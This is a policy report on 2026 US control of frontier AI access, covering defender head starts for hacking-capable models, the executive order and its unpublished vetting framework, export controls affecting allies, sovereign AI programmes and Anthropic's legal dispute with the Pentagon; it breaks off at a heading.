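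The jailbreak was also a weak reason to restrict Mythos 5, because its users already had most of the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. Officials may have had another reason. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that the administration suspected that a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos had ties to China. But a source close to Anthropic told them that the government had asked Anthropic several weeks earlier to cut off a telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had quickly done so.

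## Who chooses the first users of a new model?

Until June 2026, the company that built a model decided who could use it first, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let selected defenders use their best hacking models before the public. Since then, the US government has helped choose the first users, under rules it has not published. Defenders with early access have found tens of thousands of possible software flaws, but programmers have fixed only a small share of them.

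### How a head start is meant to work

Giving defenders a powerful tool before attackers can get it is called differential access. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, set out the case for it in cybersecurity. Their report, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was written for AI developers. It describes three approaches, which IAPS matches to the level of risk:

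- Promote Access is for low-risk capabilities. The developer opens the tool to everyone and encourages important defenders to adopt it.
- Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls distribution and serves certain defenders first.
- Deny by Default is for the most dangerous capabilities. Almost nobody gets the tool, but defenders still come first, so that they can prepare for the day an adversary has something similar.

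Suppose a developer gives a new model to a browser company two months before the public. The company's engineers use it to search their code, check which of the reported flaws are real, write repairs and send users an update. By the time attackers get the model, the flaws it would have found are gone. For this to work:

time to find + check + repair + install < length of the head start

The developer only partly controls how long a head start lasts. It ends when the developer releases the model widely, but also when criminals gain access or another company publishes an equally good model. In mid-2026, open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, which roughly limits any head start to that length. Installing repairs is often the slowest step for defenders. Hospitals often need more than a year, and attackers can study a published repair to learn what the flaw was.

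Head starts therefore favour companies that write widely used software and can update it automatically. One repair by Apple or Microsoft protects many people who never had access to the model. A local water utility has little code of its own to repair and may have nobody to install other people's repairs. *The dual-use gap*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that attackers can reuse a method on many weak targets, while a defence has to work in each organisation's mix of old and new systems.

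### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders access to its unreleased model Mythos Preview. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*, the first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, partly to pay for repairs.

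The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to about 200, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says the newcomers came from more than 15 countries.

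OpenAI favoured wider access with graduated safeguards. According to Lawfare, OpenAI's trusted access programme offers qualifying defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it would use Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing, to expand access and loosen the model's restrictions on security work. It does not appear to have published how many organisations take part or how many flaws they have fixed, so nearly all the evidence on results comes from Glasswing.

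### Have the head starts produced repairs?

Organisations that used Mythos Preview on their own code have fixed many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Together, the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws. Anthropic gave no total for the partners' fixes, because publishing details before users have updated would help attackers.

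Progress in open-source software has been much slower. Anthropic itself used its models to search more than 1,000 projects. It hired six security firms to check the findings before reporting them to the maintainers, the programmers, often volunteers, who look after each project. The May figures below come from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, and the November figures come from a public dashboard run by Anthropic (2026).

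| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Most of the findings are probably real, since the security firms confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 they had checked by November. But about 28,000 had reached neither a security firm nor a maintainer. Maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic counts a flaw as repaired once the maintainers release a fix, even if nobody has installed it.

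Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks even these figures overstate the project's success. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, 15 more than in September. But the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose by about 200 in two months, from the 421 repairs that Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported for September.

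The ledger's total is probably too low, because Anthropic updates it only occasionally and Garrity has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to the company. By either count, maintainers have repaired at most about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if repairs had reached users before attackers learned of the flaws, which is the purpose of a head start. His finding that the ledger marks 1,654 entries as duplicates is more worrying. He believes that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to discover the same flaw, and that person could be an attacker.

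In October, Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, so volunteers now do some of the checking that Anthropic used to pay for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, found that 19 of the first 34 reports he assessed were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. This is consistent with the 94 percent figure, which covers findings that paid reviewers had examined and includes real bugs that a maintainer may never fix.

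Some repairs did not need early access. Business customers used a security tool based on Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. The Firefox result is better evidence that early access to a stronger model matters, because Mozilla had already searched its code with a weaker one.

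### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order gave the government a formal role in this process. It created the term "covered frontier model" for models whose hacking abilities pass a certain threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects classified government networks, decides whether a model qualifies. The agencies were to develop a classified test to inform that decision. Since the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify.

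The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers by 1 August. Under it, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner;
- work with the government to select the trusted partners.

The 30 days are for the government, not for hospitals or software companies. The order sets no minimum period between the partners' access and the public release, so defenders outside government could wait a month for a model and then get it only a few days before the public does. The order also doesn't require officials to report the flaws they find during their month, and the NSA may have reasons to keep some of them secret because it also breaks into foreign computers.

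An unsigned draft from May allowed the government 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

Other parts of the order concern organisations that usually don't get early access to new models. It told the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

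The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as soon as possible. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites Axios reporting that the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

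The partners' head start was therefore about 12 days, slightly less than maintainers needed on average to repair one serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. It could have helped a company with its own security team and automatic updates, but it was far too short for a hospital. A delay of that length is better suited to letting officials examine the model than to letting defenders repair their systems.

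The government's influence soon reached the companies' own programmes. On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House replied that participation was voluntary. That does not quite answer the report, because a company can join voluntarily and still need permission for each customer.

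### A framework that nobody outside can read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

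Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in the news article *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would spare some open models from review. The exemption may be harmless if it covers only models too weak to reach the NSA's threshold. If it depends on cost alone, a cheap model that is good at hacking could escape review, and its developer could not withdraw it after publishing the weights.

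Large companies saw the framework before their competitors did. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the preview had largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published. Early access lets large companies design their tests and release dates around the framework before start-ups can read it and prepare.

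Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Altman disclosed a review of Astra and called the process "productive".

In October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, or whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December, there was no sign that the White House had published the text. The next Congress may press harder for its release, because Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

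### How voluntary is the arrangement?

Formally, a developer can refuse to take part, and the order creates no penalty for doing so. No developer is publicly known to have suffered for staying out of the framework itself. The shutdown of Fable 5 came before the framework was finished and relied on export law.

In practice, any leading developer considering a refusal would remember that shutdown. OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government took Anthropic's models offline, although its chief executive plainly disliked the change. Mondaq's analysis had predicted in June that participation might become nearly compulsory because companies that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

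Critics with different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), calls the result an involuntary system of advance approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it de facto licensing, as does Lee's technology newsletter article *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), written after the delay of GPT-5.6.

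The arrangement is comparable to licensing in that the government can delay a release. But unlike most applicants for an ordinary licence, an AI developer has no published criteria to meet and no formal decision to challenge. By its own terms, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. For the few companies at the frontier, the arrangement is voluntary mainly in the legal sense, though smaller companies whose models fall below the threshold can ignore it.

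### Should the government choose?

There are good reasons not to leave the choice to the companies. A developer may favour its customers and investors, and even an honest choice can look suspicious. Amazon was both one of Glasswing's first partners and a large investor in Anthropic. Early access also gives a bank or security company an advantage over its competitors, so being chosen has commercial value unrelated to public safety.

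The government also has intelligence that companies lack. It may know that an applicant has ties to a foreign spy agency, or that attackers are about to target a particular kind of equipment. In an IAPS memo, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the company programmes are too narrow and that the administration should lead an effort to expand them. Kraprayoon also worked on the 2025 report. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* would have the government, among other tasks, evaluate models with hacking abilities. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes giving federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors access to full-strength tools, with a log of every use and a quick way to add defenders during a major attack.

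These arguments are most persuasive for organisations that no AI company has a commercial reason to serve. Anthropic can work out for itself that Microsoft and the Linux Foundation should have early access, because so many people use their software. It has less reason to look for the water utility whose failure would do the most damage.

The main objection is that the government has not said how it chooses the first users. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold it from the Democratic one. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no way to tell. Mondaq's analysis notes that the order contains no criteria for selecting trusted partners, and advises companies to approach the responsible agencies early to improve their chances. Large companies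 with Washington lawyers can follow that advice more easily than rural hospitals.

It is also unclear whether the government has enough experts. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, called CAISI until recently, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The NSA has far more resources, but the public cannot check its classified test.

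*AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*, from R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that finding and patching flaws does more for security than restricting access to the best tools. The Glasswing figures support the emphasis on patching, since a shortage of people to check and repair flaws has held the project back more than a shortage of access. They are weaker evidence for opening the tools to everyone, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

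If the government is in charge, one official decision can also interrupt every partner's work. According to R Street, Anthropic paused its expansion of Mythos access to 200 organisations after the June ban on foreign users.

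## What do other countries get, and how do they respond?

Friendly countries can get American chips, data centres and models, but the US government sets the terms and can change them without their consent. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for chips. In June 2026, users in allied countries lost access to two frontier models overnight, although their governments had done nothing to provoke it. Dozens of governments now fund their own AI programmes, which can reduce their dependence on the United States but will seldom end it.

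### Access as a bargaining tool

A government that controls something others need can ask for concessions in return. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the United States to ask for security commitments, purchases from approved suppliers and limits on technology cooperation with China. They give the UAE as an example.

In May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it would get at home, and to tighten its safeguards against diversion of American technology.

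The US government has released the chips in stages. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, so 35,000 would use about 1 percent of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus.

American companies in the UAE got their chips earlier than G42. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there and had licences to ship another 60,400. American companies' licence-free status also has no expiry date, unlike G42's. Export licence applications are confidential under the Export Control Reform Act, so outsiders learn about most deliveries from the companies.

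Similarly, Saudi Arabia has accepted American rules on how it may use the technology, and the Saudi company Humain plans to spend more than $100 billion and build 2,200 megawatts of data centres.

### The American AI Exports Program

Governments negotiated the Gulf agreements directly with each other. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which promotes ready-made packages of American technology to foreign buyers. The department now calls it the American SI Exports Program, using the administration's term "super intelligence".

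Each consortium, or group of companies, offers a package of computing hardware, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications. According to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, the department received 78 applications by the end of June and chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies. US trade officials will present the packages to foreign governments and businesses. From 30 November, companies can also apply with a package for a single deal, which doesn't have to include every component.

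Members of the programme get faster decisions on export licences, help from US officials abroad and access to federal financing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. Being chosen does not bring a contract. Faster licensing decisions are valuable only because BIS requires licences, so stricter export controls make membership more attractive.

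Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would make anyway. The new route for individual deals might help an American company win a contract that Huawei would otherwise get, or it might subsidise a sale that Microsoft had nearly completed. To tell these cases apart, officials would need to ask what the buyer would do without American support.

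### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. The United States announced it in December 2025. By July 2026, 24 governments had joined its declaration, according to Kerry's Brookings Institution commentary, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that the State Department started a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies.

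On 15 November, the United States and nine other countries signed another statement, the San Francisco Declaration. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) lists the others as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The ten countries called protecting AI supply chains a "shared endeavour" and proposed five working groups, on subjects such as supply chain cooperation and AI security. They also supported cooperation on enforcing each country's rules for sensitive technology, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

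So far the members have mostly agreed on principles. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed in San Francisco, although advanced chipmaking depends most on their companies ASML and TSMC. China makes 94 percent of the world's permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*, and signing a declaration does not add production capacity elsewhere. The article suggests judging the declaration by whether it changes how partners get chips, minerals and energy infrastructure.

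Membership did not exempt Singapore from American controls. The day after Singapore signed, BIS announced that companies would need a licence to send advanced chips there.

### Selling chips with conditions attached

A conditional export control allows a sale only if the buyer accepts certain restrictions, during the sale or afterwards. It gives the government an option between blocking a sale and allowing it without further control.

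Legal conditions are the buyer's promises about who may use the chips, how it will guard them and what it will report. A buyer that breaks them may lose access to the next generation of chips, a serious penalty because AI chips go out of date quickly. The conditions can also affect the buyer's customers. For example, the November rule limits renting to Chinese companies.

Technical conditions, such as the location check described earlier, are built into the hardware. Researchers have also proposed chips that work at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that a buyer could run models but not assemble a large training cluster. In another design, the chip counts its calculations and slows down when it reaches a limit. To keep using it, the owner needs a new permit, signed with a key that only the regulator or manufacturer holds.

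Such a permit would be easier to enforce than a promise, but it would let someone abroad disable equipment the buyer had paid for, so a hospital or an army would have good reason to refuse it.

#### Does selling widely protect American influence?

GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, written early in Trump's second term, argues for promoting American AI in strategically important countries while keeping controls on China. The US government would help finance data centres, train people to use the technology and negotiate trade agreements that favour American suppliers with strong security. The expected benefits are income, closer partnerships and fewer markets for Chinese companies.

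Fear of Chinese competition is a better reason to keep selling American AI models abroad than to keep selling chips. Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia for many foreign customers, but a customer that loses an American model can download a Chinese replacement the same day, even if the Chinese model is several months behind.

### What allies lost in June 2026

The foreign organisations that lost access to Mythos on 12 June included hospitals and power and water companies, which had used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The European Union was still seeking access to study the model, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Foreign diplomats had already complained to Kerry that Project Glasswing initially included only American participants.

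Woodward and Rogoyski write that companies using Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access too, because the order applied to the developer. Some had built a model into their daily operations and had to stop in the middle of a task. Their plans for losing a supplier covered bankruptcies and technical failures, but not a government order that the supplier could not reverse.

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) concluded that allied governments can't rely on American frontier AI for their operations. According to CEPA, the US and UK governments had both tested Fable 5 before its release. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says instead that Anthropic skipped the voluntary testing period. If CEPA is right, testing the model did not protect Britain from the shutdown.

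Britain's early access to models also depended on American approval. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the UK's AI Security Institute, but reversed that request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

#### The G7 talks on trusted partners

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still offline. They discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the models despite the American restrictions, and some raised the idea with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the opening dinner. Diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies.

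The G7's joint statement did not create such a scheme. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders instead asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, he argued that broader access was in America's interest because nobody would buy its AI if they feared a sudden shutdown.

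Lutnick restored foreign defenders' access on 30 June, but not through a G7 agreement. Restoring access made a G7 scheme less urgent, and the G7 does not appear to have announced one since. Allies therefore still appear to have no agreed protection against another order.

### What can a sovereign AI programme buy?

Sovereign AI means AI that a country can use without another government's permission. About 46 countries are spending public money on about 135 such projects, according to Kerry. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the June shutdown "another wake-up call" for Europe.

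Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish sovereignty over running models from sovereignty over training frontier models. A country has sovereignty over running models if it can keep the weights on computers it controls and operate them under its own laws, which many countries can afford. Sovereignty over training would mean building a new frontier model at home whenever the leaders released a better one, and almost no country can afford that.

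| What a government might buy | Estimated cost | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| An existing open-weight model adapted to a national language | Under $10 million per model | Frontier ability |
| People to test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Its own models and chips |
| Domestic computers to run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Chips made at home; access to the latest closed models |
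| A cluster of 100,000 chips | $3–5 billion | Researchers who know how to train a frontier model |
| One frontier model in late 2027 | $1–3 billion | The money and computing power to replace it the next year |

The estimates are rough, but the difference is large. A country that builds only the last two items also has to keep paying, because the computing cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. But reaching any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap, so a determined country can build something like last year's best model.

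An older model is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code. But a defender that relies on it may miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model can find.

Even rich countries depend on imported chips. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Europe would import these chips, and five gigafactories would have about 500,000 in total, fewer than the 550,000 already in Colossus 2. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry does.

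Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The UK is paying for public computing power, people who can test models, and an open-weight national model planned for late 2026, rather than a cluster of that size. These investments give it a fallback but can't guarantee access to American frontier models.

The Center for a New American Security tracked these programmes around the world. Woodward and Rogoyski cite its figures, which show that about 70 percent of projects had a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American. A government that moves its data from an American cloud company to a national data centre that uses Nvidia chips gains control over the data, but still needs American permission to replace the chips.

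#### The example of satellite navigation

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with the Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, then kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

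The example shows that allies will pay to avoid a possible shutdown even if they have never experienced one. Their chances of success with AI look worse, because a navigation system stays useful for many years once its satellites are in orbit, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

### Chinese models and shared computers

Most countries can more easily protect themselves by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, which no foreign government can switch off. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. At the cluster prices in the table, one installation would cost about $2–3 million, though a government with many users would need more chips.

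The supply of new open-weight models is less secure. In July, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department asking for safeguards based on how capable a model is and who uses it, not on whether its weights are public. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on the other side.

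Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and regularly practise switching to them. They also recommend two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries. A country that uses Kimi K3 only through a foreign website can lose it as suddenly as it lost Fable 5.

Small countries can share the cost of supercomputers. The European Union runs supercomputers jointly through its EuroHPC programme, and in 2026 the UAE financed one in India with American chips. China's President Xi Jinping proposed another kind of pooling, an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

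Pooling makes better equipment affordable, but partners have to agree in advance who gets priority in an emergency. Pooling also leaves them dependent on whoever supplies the chips or, under Xi's proposal, the cloud.

### China's plans to control its own models

On 7 July, Reuters reported that China was also considering export controls on AI models. According to FDD's summary, the Commerce Ministry had discussed them with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Less capable models would need a simple licence, and the strongest ones would face much closer control and monitoring. The ministry also wanted harsher criminal penalties for copying Chinese models through distillation.

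The proposals also covered open-weight models, and blocking exports of such a model would in practice mean blocking its publication. This would conflict with Xi's promise to help developing countries through open-source AI. The discussions had not ended the publication of strong models by August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

If China adopted the controls, countries could keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get better ones. American restrictions on Chinese models would add to the problem. A government that relies on American services and Chinese downloads should plan for losing either.

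### The US–China AI talks

The two main suppliers of frontier AI have also begun to talk about its risks. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is for urgent messages about AI incidents. Trump and Xi had still not settled its details when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

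After that meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise is hard to check because a foreign government can't easily tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or just approved it.

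These are small steps compared with a treaty on AI development. At the same summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two countries still disagreed about chips and export controls. An incident channel could benefit everyone by helping to stop a runaway AI system or a misunderstood cyberattack from becoming a military crisis. But other countries have no part in it, and it does not give them access to models.

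### Can one policy both promote and withhold?

The administration can sell AI to friends and deny it to rivals without contradicting itself, as long as its controls distinguish between them. In June they didn't, because Lutnick's order treated a Canadian company like a Chinese one while his department was accepting applications to sell American AI abroad.

The policy in November was more selective but still inconsistent. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced the 33 export consortia, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report. BIS released its new chip controls the same day. A Malaysian company could now expect American officials to offer it an AI package and then require a licence for the chips inside. Smuggling is a real problem in Malaysia, so the licence may be justified. But exempting data centres with American parent companies also favours American cloud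 companies over local ones, encouraging the dependence that sovereign AI programmes try to reduce.

Kerry expects the June order to do lasting damage because he saw something similar as acting Commerce Secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance of international email. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers looked for suppliers outside the United States. The administration later published more about its surveillance and added safeguards for foreigners, but European judges still struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States.

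That history suggests that trust takes longer to restore than access, but not that customers will leave. American technology companies remained dominant in Europe after 2013. After an 18-day shutdown, governments may likewise pay for fallback systems while their businesses keep buying the best American models.

The US government could reassure buyers by promising allies notice before a shutdown and exemptions for their cyber defenders. These promises would make American AI easier to sell, but they would also make it harder to withdraw a dangerous model within hours. Officials would have to decide which emergencies justify breaking these promises.

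## Could these levers concentrate power without accountability?

They could, and there is already some evidence of it, the strongest of which concerns selective targeting. In August 2026, a federal court found that the Trump administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it, although an appeals court in Washington rejected that explanation a month later when it reviewed a narrower measure. ECRA limits court review, and agencies keep some of their standards secret, but nobody has shown that officials used either to reward friends. The evidence that companies or personal ties have influenced export decisions is circumstantial. Warnings that a small group could seize power through exclusive access to AI are still predictions.

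### What can a court review?

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. It normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain the final version. Anyone harmed by the decision can then ask a court to overturn it as "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency's reasons contradict its own evidence.

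The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore put a rule into force before it hears from the public, as it did in November 2026, and need not convince a judge that the rule is reasonable. However, BIS must give a company notice and offer it a hearing before imposing a fine.

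A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution, for example by punishing it for its opinions. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said it would not read a law as blocking constitutional claims unless Congress had made that intention clear.

A company can also claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, or outside the powers Congress gave them. To win, it must usually show that they broke a clear and specific prohibition, which is much harder than showing that they decided badly. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds. FedEx made an ultra vires claim against BIS and lost. So did Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that asked the courts to suspend its place on the Entity List.

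This would have mattered in June if a lawsuit over the Fable order had reached a judge. Anthropic or a customer might have had to show that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reading of the law was plainly beyond his powers, not just wrong.

Congress has exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act for decades because judges know little about foreign armies and a public comment period gives buyers time to stock up. The exemption dates from a time when the controls mostly affected shipments to foreign buyers, but it now also covers a decision to switch off a service that Americans use at work.

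### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The fullest public record of how the administration treats an AI company comes from a dispute under procurement law, which allows much closer court review than ECRA does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the two sides agreed on most of the facts.

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

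In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet fight autonomously with enough reliability, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The dispute then escalated within two weeks:

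- On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.
- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and called it a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade companies that do business with the military to do any business with Anthropic.
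- On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page memo giving the reasons.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes.
- On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both California and Washington, because a different court reviews each statute.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
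|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

#### The government's case

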